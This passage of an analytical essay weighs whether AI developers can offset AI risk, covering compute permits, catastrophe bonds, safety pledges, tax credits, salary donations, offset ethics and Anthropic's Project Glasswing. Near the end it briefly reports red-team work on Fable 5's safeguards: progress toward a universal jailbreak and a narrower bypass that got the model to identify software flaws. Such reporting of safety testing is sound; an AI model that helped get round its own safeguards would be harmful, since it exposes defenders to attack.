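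These problems don't make a permit system unenforceable, but developers have more reason to evade it as the price of permits rises. Christoph aims to make compliance cheaper than evasion. If permits cost $2 million each, a developer with a multiplier of 1 would save $40 million by hiding 20 units of compute, so the expected penalty would have to be more than $40 million.

The market might also work badly because it would have so few participants. *Trading Frictions in Dynamic Cap-and-Trade Markets* (Borri, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 2.7 million transactions in the EU's carbon market between 2005 and 2021 and finds that about 40 per cent of operators do not trade in a given year. A carbon market with thousands of participants can still work when many of them don't trade. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, and because they compete directly, one might refuse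 to sell permits to a rival or buy extra permits to hold the rival back.

### A scheme for saving electricity

Bornstein and Bedi also propose a cap-and-trade system for AI, but theirs is meant to reduce energy use and help smaller companies and academics compete. Large AI companies would receive free allowances for the electricity they use to run models for customers, and could sell or save any they didn't need. The allowances would not cover training, because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on all AI development would be unrealistic and harm research. A company could therefore train a dangerous model without using any allowances.

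Each company's allowances come from a formula:

**allowances = the company's own computation × benchmark × assistance factor**

The benchmark is an amount of electricity per computation, and a company that uses less has spare allowances. The assistance factor lets the regulator favour or penalise particular companies. Allowances scale with each company's own computation, so the regulator would issue twice as many if every company doubled its computation. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to tighten each year, but total electricity use would fall only if the benchmark tightened faster than computation grew. The scheme sets no fixed total, despite its name, and in that respect it is closer to what they call a credit programme.

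They prove that companies would compute less under the scheme. In their model, a company weighs the better performance from more computation against a cost of *a* per unit. Each unit also uses up an allowance the company could have sold for *b*, so the full cost is *a* + *b*. The company's best amount of computation falls from (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) to (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)), where *k* describes how quickly extra computation reduces the model's errors. With *k* = 1, *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, it falls from 1 to 0.5. But the proof covers a single year and treats the company's allowance as fixed. If heavier use this year earns a larger allowance later, the company recovers some of the cost and has less reason to cut back.

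Bornstein and Bedi propose giving allowances away because they fear that companies would otherwise move to countries without a cap. Christoph's proposed auctions would face the same risk. He suggests that coalitions of countries recognise each other's audits, which would help only if the countries with the most data centres joined.

Bornstein and Bedi also discuss two objections to regulation. The first is that it slows growth, by around 0.8 per cent a year between 1980 and 2012 according to one estimate they cite. The second is that national security may require unrestricted AI development. They answer that mild incentives can make companies more efficient without stopping their growth. This reply is less useful to Christoph, whose cap would directly restrict the training of the most advanced models.

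### Bonds that pay after a catastrophe

The capital that banks must hold can absorb losses, but a compute permit provides no money for people harmed by an AI model. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose raising such money through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, and the AI developer pays them for taking the risk. If a defined disaster occurs, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards payouts.

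Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 per cent of the invested money a year. Investors would want an extra return of four to six times that, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 per cent a year. If five developers paid $10 million each, the $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. An attack that badly damaged a power grid, one of their examples of a catastrophe, could cost far more. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, depending partly on whether regulators made the bonds compulsory.

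The developer's payments would also vary with a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of its safety practices. Evaluators would need much the same information for this index as for Christoph's multiplier. A developer with an inflated score would pay too little for its bond, whereas one with too low a multiplier could also train a larger model than the regulator intended. The bonds are other compensation, because they would provide money for victims but Reti and Weil do not claim that a developer that issues one adds no net risk.

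In the AI Frontiers article, they argue that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, this would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators have assumed. But investors might also refuse because the terms were unclear, or because an AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of their technology shares. According to his AI Frontiers profile, Reti runs a start-up that works on measuring AI risk, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

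The payment terms would be difficult to write. Payment could depend on a court judgment, which would be accurate but slow, or on a measurable event, which would be faster but harder to define. It could also depend on total losses across the industry, but each developer would then have less reason to be careful. One reader of AI Frontiers asked what would happen if an AI helped someone obtain a biological weapon that a human then used. Another objected that after the worst catastrophes there would be "no courts, no measurement, no industry".

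Another worry is moral hazard, meaning that insured people take more risks. A LawAI blog post acknowledges this danger but argues that insurers can still reduce harm where their customers already had too little reason to be careful.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, notes that an extreme catastrophe may leave few people or companies to hold responsible. He proposes that the government insure AI developers and charge them compulsory fees in advance, based on experts' estimates of the risk. Such a fee could deter a developer even if nobody would be left to claim a payout, but a developer willing to pay it could still take the risk.

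## Pledges to pay for safety research

Trout's insurance fees would be compulsory, whereas AI companies have voluntarily promised money and computing power for safety, usually as a share of a budget or a sum in dollars. They have not called these promises offsets, but when a company builds risky models and also funds work on their risks, it is easy to count the funding as compensation for the risks. Some people in AI safety have suggested that employees offset their own work in this way, using their salaries.

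### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company admitted that it had no solution yet and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that less than a year later both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. Executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips, and one source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

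Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". When five US senators asked about the pledge in July 2024, OpenAI replied that it was keeping the pledge and had always meant the computing power for safety work across the whole company. However, OpenAI had announced the pledge together with the new team, and many people had assumed that the team would get all the computing power.

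Outsiders could not settle the matter because they did not know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 or which work it counted as safety. Even the team did not know the schedule. One source told Kahn that the promise might have meant 20 per cent a year for four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent a year at first with most of it in the fourth year.

The table shows how much these readings differ if OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year and tripled it every year, to 2,700 units in the fourth. The starting capacity and growth rate are invented.

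| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2% |
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% |
| A fifth of the 2023 capacity, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 0.5% |
| A fifth of each year's capacity | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 20% |

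The words "secured to date" rule out the reading in the last row, which is how many people understood the pledge. Because OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had already secured, the promised amount becomes a smaller part of its total compute as the company grows. If OpenAI planned to deliver most of the promised compute at the end, nobody could prove before July 2027 that it had broken its word.

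In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2026) writes that the team got only 1 to 2 per cent, and he presents this as a broken promise. It was one if he means a share of the 2023 capacity. However, the table shows that 2 per cent of all the compute over four years would fulfil the most generous reading of the wording.

An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could count the compute, just as a regulator could under Christoph's permit scheme. Deciding which work counts as safety research would be harder. Even if OpenAI delivered all the compute it pledged and researchers used it, that wouldn't show that any risk had fallen.

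### A third of the budget

A pledge to spend a fixed share of each year's budget on safety would keep pace as a company grew. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety.

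A company could raise safety's share of its research budget to a third by moving money from other research or by adding new money. Suppose it spends $30 million of a $1 billion research budget on safety. It could keep the same total, raise safety spending to $333 million and cut other research from $970 million to $667 million, which would probably slow the development of dangerous capabilities. Or it could keep spending $970 million on other research and add $455 million for safety. Both would meet the target, but only the cut would avoid some of the risk, as the mitigation hierarchy requires.

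A ratio of spending also differs from a ratio of losses to gains. Nobody knows how much risk a dollar of safety research removes or how much a dollar of other research adds, so there is no reason to think that the two balance at one to two. Even if they did one year, they might not the next. Bengio and colleagues ask for a third because so many technical problems remain unsolved, and they want governments to regulate AI as well. They don't claim that a third would cancel the risk.

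### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

When OpenAI restructured as a for-profit business in October 2025, it renamed its non-profit parent the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", meaning ways to reduce the risks of AI. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the foundation gave no timetable. The foundation has not announced how it will divide the money between the two causes.

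In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in four programmes: life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and communities. Some months later the head of the resilience programme, Wojciech Zaremba, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was still finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants. That would be about half of one per cent of the $25 billion.

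Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the foundation's tax filing shows about $41 million in grants in 2025. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million in the eight months to December 2026. These more recent totals combine all the programmes, including resilience and medicine, so the public cannot tell how much the foundation has paid to reduce risks from AI.

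Some of the planned work could produce gains that BBOP would recognise. Zaremba wants to help poorly funded organisations defend their computers, and to improve protective equipment and indoor air cleaning against engineered pandemics. If inspectors could measure how much less likely an attack on a clinic had become, and the foundation matched that reduction to a particular risk from an OpenAI model, the arrangement would begin to look like an offset. The foundation doesn't attempt this. Other parts of the programme, such as studies of how AI affects young people and basic research on alignment, are further from a measurable gain.

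The OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists almost entirely of its stake in OpenAI. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. It therefore has more to spend on safety when OpenAI's business does well, much as conservation groups that sell offsets earn more when developers destroy more habitat. The foundation says the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the board in September 2026. He or others may press for grants that go against the company's interests, but the money for those grants would still depend on the company's success.

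Some companies pledge their own products instead of cash. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment that includes subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on Tinker, the company's model-training service, for safety research on models with public weights. The company had recently released two such models. Dollar figures for these pledges can mislead because the company sets the price. If a service cost 30 cents to provide for every dollar charged, $1 billion of free access would cost the company $300 million. The access could be worth more or less than either figure to recipients such as hospitals.

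### Arbel's tax credits

Arbel would have the government pay for part of the research. He argues that AI developers have plenty of money but little reason to spend more of it on safety. His model is the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which used tax credits to encourage drug companies to research rare diseases. Hundreds of drugs for these diseases won approval in the following decades. A similar credit for AI safety would lower the cost of adding engineers or chips to a developer's safety team.

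*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel 2025) also proposes penalties. Companies whose AI endangered the public could have to pay a surcharge or return earlier tax benefits. Customers who bought AI products certified as safe would get a credit. In the 2026 essay, Arbel gives the example of a 10 per cent credit on the price of using a certified model, and compares the idea to American tax advantages for efficient appliances, which led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products.

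How much extra research the government gets for its money depends on how it writes the credit. Suppose a developer was going to spend $100 million on safety anyway, and a 20 per cent credit persuades it to spend $110 million. A credit on the whole amount costs taxpayers $22 million for $10 million of additional research. A credit on the increase alone costs $2 million and gives the developer the same reason to spend the extra money. But the government then has to know what the developer would have spent without the credit, and the previous year's spending, which ARI proposes using, is only a rough substitute.

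Companies might also relabel ordinary research as safety work. Arbel's 2025 paper suggests that the tax authority demand detailed documentation and use industry benchmarks to tell the two apart. His later essay cites studies showing that scores on safety benchmarks closely follow a model's general capabilities, which makes those benchmarks a poor guide. He replies that companies already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would make little sense. That is a fair answer to the worry about diversion, but a company could use a simpler tactic and claim the credit for work it had already planned that happens to make its models both safer and more useful.

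Like ARI's incentive, Arbel's credit is a subsidy, so the research it pays for does not have to balance any particular loss.

### Knowledge that everyone can use

To the extent that they pay for research, all these pledges are "other compensation" under BBOP's standard. A defender could reply that the comparison with habitat is unfair, because a restored meadow exists in one place, while every developer in the world can use the same safety method at once.

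Arbel's example is the three-point seat belt, which Volvo introduced in 1959 and let its competitors use. Volvo estimates that seat belts have since saved more than a million lives. Volvo could not plausibly have saved as many by making only its own cars safer. Research could therefore bring benefits worth many times its cost, which a hectare of new wetland cannot, and this is a good reason to fund it.

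But the design saved lives only once belts were fitted in cars. American law did not require seat belts in new cars until nine years later, and the three-point type took decades to become universal. A company that claimed the million lives in 1959 would have been counting a gain that depended on other manufacturers, legislators and drivers. For AI, Arbel worries that companies won't share their discoveries because they bear the cost while competitors benefit. He suggests patents with compulsory licences at modest fees, which would reward the inventor but spread the method more slowly than Volvo's approach.

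A baseline also limits what a funder can claim. Suppose a grant leads to a method that would prevent 10 serious incidents a year if every developer used it, and without the grant someone else would have found it three years later. The grant can then be credited only with the incidents prevented in those three years, which is 30 if every developer adopts the method and 15 if the developers who adopt it are responsible for half the incidents. If five companies each paid a fifth of the grant and each claimed the full 15, they would together report 75 prevented incidents when there were only 15. Wetland credits are tracked in a ledger that prevents this kind of double counting, but nobody keeps a similar ledger for research findings.

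Ideas that increase capabilities spread just as easily. Researchers concerned with safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. The technique makes models better at following instructions. It also helped OpenAI turn a language model into ChatGPT, and some critics think it sped up the race to build more powerful AI. Others answer that alignment research will always improve both safety and capabilities, because a model that does what people want is also a better product.

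### Donating a salary

Some people in the field have asked whether employees could privately offset harms from AI capabilities, which companies have not claimed to do. In an online discussion, a safety researcher at OpenAI proposed that safety staff at AI companies pledge not to work on capabilities. Another participant suggested that employees instead pledge to donate to safety causes to offset some or all of the harm from their capabilities work. This suggestion was modeled on Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to charity, and FarmKind, which invites people who eat meat to donate to charities that help farm animals.

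The participant asked what share of a salary would be enough, and listed possibilities from 1 per cent to 200. Someone answered that it was probably around 100 per cent on average but varied a great deal. The reasoning was that a unit of safety does perhaps 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities does harm, but that safety is hard to buy with money. A simple formula makes these assumptions explicit:

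**share of salary = 1 ÷ (value of safety work × efficiency of donations)**

This calculation assumes that one unit of safety work offsets 20 units of capabilities work. Efficiency is the amount of safety work a donated dollar buys, relative to the amount of capabilities work a dollar of salary buys. If the two amounts are equal, an employee needs to give only 5 per cent of their salary. If a donated dollar buys a twentieth as much, the employee must give the whole salary, and if it buys a hundredth as much, they owe five times their salary. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence for the value of 20 or for the efficiency, and plausible changes to these numbers move the required donation from a trivial share of salary to more than the employee can pay.

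The participant who raised the idea also favoured a universal pledge of 10 per cent of salary, arguing that the world spends about 1,000 times as much on capabilities as on safety and that the pledge would cut this ratio to about 10 to 1. The ratio would fall that far only if all capabilities spending went on salaries. If salaries made up a fifth of the spending and computers most of the rest, a tenth of salaries would be 2 per cent of the total, and the ratio would be about 50 to 1.

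Several people objected to the proposal itself. One said that nobody can offset "creating a world ender", and that some harms would require a far larger donation than people used to offsetting would expect. Another pointed out that "safety causes" is too vague, since the money might speed up capabilities or make systems harder to align.

A third objection concerned people who join an AI company because they believe they can make it safer. If they donate to groups with the same outlook, the job and the donation both depend on that outlook being right. Suppose the job does 10 units of good if the outlook is right and 10 units of harm if it is wrong, and the donation does 5 units of good or harm in the same circumstances. The donation then does good only when the job has done no harm to offset, and if the outlook is wrong, it raises the total harm from 10 units to 15.

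The objector thought that offsetting could still work if donors chose causes that hedge against their own mistakes. For example, a researcher who fears having helped a company move too fast could support a group that campaigns for legal limits on such companies. The donation would do the most good if the researcher's choice of job had been wrong. This is better than a donation that repeats the mistake. However, many employees would be uncomfortable funding their employer's opponents, and they would have to identify correctly how they might be wrong.

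Donating may also strengthen the motives that a pledge should weaken. Someone who gives to a cause they admire has a reason to keep earning a high salary, and so to do what the company asks. One participant suggested that employees who want to resist this pressure should give nearly everything they earn above about $100,000 to a random, ineffective charity. Their salary would then influence their decisions much less. This would be useless as an offset, but it may protect their judgement better than a carefully chosen donation would.

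### From carbon to murder

The philosopher John Broome argues in *Climate Matters* (2012) that people who emit greenhouse gases harm others and so fail in a duty of justice, but that those who offset all their emissions do no such harm. His argument suits carbon dioxide well, because a tonne removed anywhere cancels a tonne emitted anywhere else.

In *Moral Offsetting* (2019), Thomas Foerster asks whether the idea extends to other conduct, such as eating meat and then giving to an animal charity, and whether the main moral theories can allow it. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can easily accept an offset that leaves the world no worse. Someone who believes in rights will find it harder to accept, because the charity doesn't help the animals the donor ate. Foerster distinguishes offsetting from moral licensing, the psychological tendency to behave worse after doing something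 good. A person can offset a harm without becoming more willing to cause it.

Murder is the usual counterexample to offsetting. A man who kills his neighbour cannot undo the wrong by saving two strangers, just as the factory owner cannot undo his by donating to a hospital. One participant in the online discussion raised the murder example against donations from AI staff. The person who had suggested the donations replied that few people regard capabilities work as anything like murder, and that carbon offsets seem morally acceptable.

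Scott Alexander, in *Contra Askell on Moral Offsets* (2017), distinguishes acts that make the world worse from acts that break a moral rule. In his view, a donation can make up for the first kind of act but does not excuse breaking the rule against killing. The distinction helps in clear cases, but people who accept it could still disagree about whether training a dangerous AI model breaks a moral rule.

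Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity offer a more precise test in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022). They argue that it can be permissible to impose an excessive risk on others and then reduce risk by the same amount, if the two acts together leave nobody at greater risk. Carbon offsets can pass this test because emissions add to a shared danger. Murder fails it because the neighbour's risk of death has risen to certainty, and helping the strangers does not lower it.

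A donation meant to offset harm from AI can pass or fail Barry and Cullity's test, depending on how it spreads the reduction in risk. Suppose a researcher's work raises the yearly chance of a serious cyberattack by 1 in 10,000 at each of 1,000 hospitals. A donation that pays for repairs at all of them, and lowers each hospital's chance by the same amount, passes because it leaves none worse off. If the donation instead lowers the chance by 2 in 10,000 at half the hospitals, the expected number of attacks still returns to its original level, but the donation fails the test because the other 500 hospitals face more risk than before the researcher's work.

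A donation could pass this test even for loss of control over AI. That catastrophe would affect everyone, so a donation that lowered its probability by as much as the donor's work had raised it would leave nobody at greater risk. Nobody could offset a world-ending harm after it happened, but beforehand the main obstacle is measurement. A laboratory can weigh a tonne of carbon dioxide, but nobody can measure how much one researcher or one grant has changed the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The test also depends on people's actual risk, not the donor's beliefs about it, so if the donor's estimate is too optimistic, people who never agreed to the exchange bear the extra danger.

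### Whether paying leads to more harm

Critics of offsets often cite moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after doing something good, as a reason to expect more harm. Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg (2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*. In a typical study, some people do or recall something good, and researchers compare their later behaviour with that of a control group. The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small. The true effect may be smaller, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) corrected for this in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, one method gave an effect of 0.18 and another gave −0.05, which is close to zero.

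Verena Tiefenbeck and colleagues (2013), in *For better or for worse?*, tested the effect outside the laboratory by giving some residents of a 154-flat apartment complex weekly feedback on their water use. These residents used 6 per cent less water than the control group, but their electricity use rose by 5.6 per cent. They had not bought an offset, so the experiment shows only that effort on one problem can weaken effort on another.

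Studies of people who paid to balance their own pollution are closer to the question. *The behavioral response to voluntary provision of an environmental public good* (Grant Jacobsen, Matthew Kotchen and Michael Vandenbergh, 2012) used electricity bills from Memphis, Tennessee, where households could pay extra to support green power. Households that bought the minimum amount increased their electricity use by 2.5 per cent after joining, while those that bought more did not change their use. *Does Absolution Promote Sin?* (Matthew Harding and David Rapson, 2019) found a rise of 1 to 3 per cent among households whose utility promised to offset all the emissions from their electricity. Both studies compared participants with other households over time, but participants chose to join, and households that expected to use more power may have been more likely to do so.

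Even if the offsets caused these increases, the increases would seldom make the schemes harmful. Suppose a household causes 100 units of emissions, joins a scheme to offset all its emissions, and then increases them to 103. If the offsets deliver everything they promise, net emissions are zero. Maron and colleagues report a 75 per cent shortfall for many forest projects. With that shortfall, about 77 units remain, compared with 75 without the increase, so in this example poor offsets matter far more than moral licensing. The scheme would raise net emissions only if less than about 3 per cent of the promised offsets were real.

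The calculation is less reassuring for AI, where the important decision is often whether to do something at all. These households would have used electricity with or without a scheme, but a researcher who might have refused a capabilities job could take it because donating makes the work feel acceptable. If the job adds 100 units of risk and the donation removes 25, risk is 75 units higher than if the researcher had refused. None of these studies measured that kind of choice.

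An experiment on fines suggests that a payment can change what people think is allowed. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel where parents sometimes collected their children late (*A Fine is a Price*, 2000). After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels. Late collections roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had come to see lateness as a service they could buy. The fine was small, and a larger one might have deterred them.

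A company's good deeds can also make its staff behave worse. John List and Fatemeh Momeni, in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, hired more than 3,000 online workers for a short task and told some of them that the employer gave to charity. Roughly a fifth more of these workers cheated than in the comparison group. The result shows that employees can feel licensed to misbehave by a donation that someone else made. But the workers cheated their employer, not the public, so it does not show that a safety pledge would make engineers careless about dangerous models.

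## Project Glasswing and the hacking ability of Claude Mythos

Most safety grants and donations do not target a particular risk that the funder creates. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, came closer to doing so in April 2026. It had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It withheld the model from the public and gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes this as an urgent attempt to use the model for defence before similar abilities spread.

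Project Glasswing is the closest real case in AI to a like-for-like offset, although Anthropic does not call it one. A model that could help attackers break into software is helping defenders fix software. Withholding the model is avoidance, the first step of the mitigation hierarchy, and the repairs are the compensating gain. The repairs would have to balance the remaining risk, for example that someone steals the model or that a later public version helps attackers despite its safeguards.

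### Who got access

Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and participants would pay once the credits ran out. It also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software. Anyone may inspect and reuse the code of such software, and volunteers often maintain it.

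On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also had access. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could scan their own code with a newer version of the model, and that Anthropic was offering another $35 million in credits for open-source security. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

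### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic reported in the first update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Anthropic did not say how many flaws its partners had fixed in total.

The record for open-source software is more detailed because Anthropic (2026) keeps a running count on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May figures to a security mailing list.

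| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share of reported flaws rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number still unpatched roughly tripled. Some of those reports will be mistaken. Outside security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without that check. Anthropic also learns of some patches late, because maintainers do not always announce them.

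The main shortage is of people to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, and write and release a fix, which took two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic's original commitments were poorly suited to this problem, because it offered 25 times as much in credits for running the model as it gave in cash to open-source groups.

### Why a count of repairs is a poor unit

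The gain from Project Glasswing is of the same broad kind as the risk from Claude Mythos's hacking ability. It matches that risk much more closely than a research grant would, because attackers cannot use a repaired flaw. However, the number of repairs does not measure how much the chance of an attack has fallen.

As an invented example, suppose a company's network has ten serious flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. An attacker has a 5 per cent chance of finding and exploiting each flaw without the model, and a 20 per cent chance with it. If the chances are independent, the model raises the attacker's chance of getting in from 40 per cent to 89 per cent. Fixing five flaws lowers it only to 67 per cent, so the company could fix half its flaws and still be worse off than before the model existed. It would have to fix eight to be at least as safe as before.

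The flaws also differ in importance. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. A scheme that gave credit according to the developer's own ratings would overstate the gain.

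Nor do repairs to software make up for other dangers. Anthropic says that models of this class could also help with risky biological research.

Anthropic publishes counts of flaws and patches but does not estimate the attacks the patches prevented or the risk they would have to balance. Under BBOP's definitions, Project Glasswing is therefore "other compensation" rather than an offset, though it is unusually well targeted.

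### Whether defenders needed this model

Some of the repairs would have happened anyway. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. An offset account would not credit those. Some of the funding also has a precedent. In March 2026, before Glasswing began, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others. Two of the groups managing that money later received a combined $2.5 million of Anthropic's donations.

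It is harder to say whether defenders needed Mythos Preview at all. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, an independent research group, distinguishes the ability to find flaws from the ability to exploit them. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploitation, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It considers this a clear and large advance.

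The evidence about finding flaws is weaker. The number of publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge of spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them as widely. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

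This makes it harder to count Glasswing as an offset. The added danger comes mainly from Mythos's greater ability to exploit flaws, which is well established. The benefit comes from finding and fixing flaws, and older models may have been nearly good enough for that. Anthropic could perhaps have achieved much of the benefit by spending $100 million on scans with a less dangerous model. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. That is over three times the open-source total for the period to November, although companies can fix their own code faster than volunteers can, and the flaws may have been less serious.

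Mythos Preview probably added something, though less than the raw number of discoveries suggests. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with the model as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Epoch AI also says the model raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, and Cisco's security chief makes a similar point in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026). Fewer false alarms save human time, which defenders lack most.

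### What the head start bought

Like a wetland bank, Glasswing was meant to produce its gains before the loss. Anthropic's public release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing's launch, tested this arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* explains that Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which succeeded Mythos Preview and went to Glasswing partners the same day. Fable 5 differs in that separate AI systems, called classifiers, screen for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model.

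By Anthropic's latest estimate before the release, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported. Nine weeks is also shorter than the 90 days that the software industry customarily allows for a fix before publishing a flaw. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune that the timing was due to "feeling more confident with our safety guardrails in place" (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026). Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built sufficiently robust safeguards.

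Anthropic asked whether the safeguards had made the risk small enough, a question that belongs to the reduction step of the mitigation hierarchy. Before allowing the release, a regulator running an offset scheme would have asked whether the repairs balanced the remaining risk.

Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had, however, made progress towards one. Amazon researchers then found a narrower way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, so the technique had exposed no ability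 unique to Mythos. The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and the models returned on 1 July.

If the safeguards mostly work, defenders have until attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after Glasswing began (OpenAI, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Epoch AI found GPT-5.5 close to an early version of Mythos Preview but well behind the version Glasswing partners used.

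Models with public weights are a greater concern because users can remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best of them trail the leading closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. At that lag, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the latest jump so quickly. A later test by NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights, had not matched it. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

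Defenders therefore probably had longer than nine weeks. Even so, nearly seven months after the launch, maintainers were known to have patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. The head start seems to have helped most at organisations like Mozilla, which had their own engineers to write and release the fixes.

### How long the protection lasts

A repair can outlast the programme that funded it, since a fixed flaw normally stays fixed. But a patch protects only those who install it, and new code brings new flaws. A stronger model may also find old flaws that Mythos Preview missed, just as Mythos Preview found one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic hopes defenders will gain a permanent advantage, and developers could help by checking new code before releasing it, but the repairs made so far cannot guarantee that advantage.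 Defenders would have to keep scanning and patching to keep balancing the risk from each new model.

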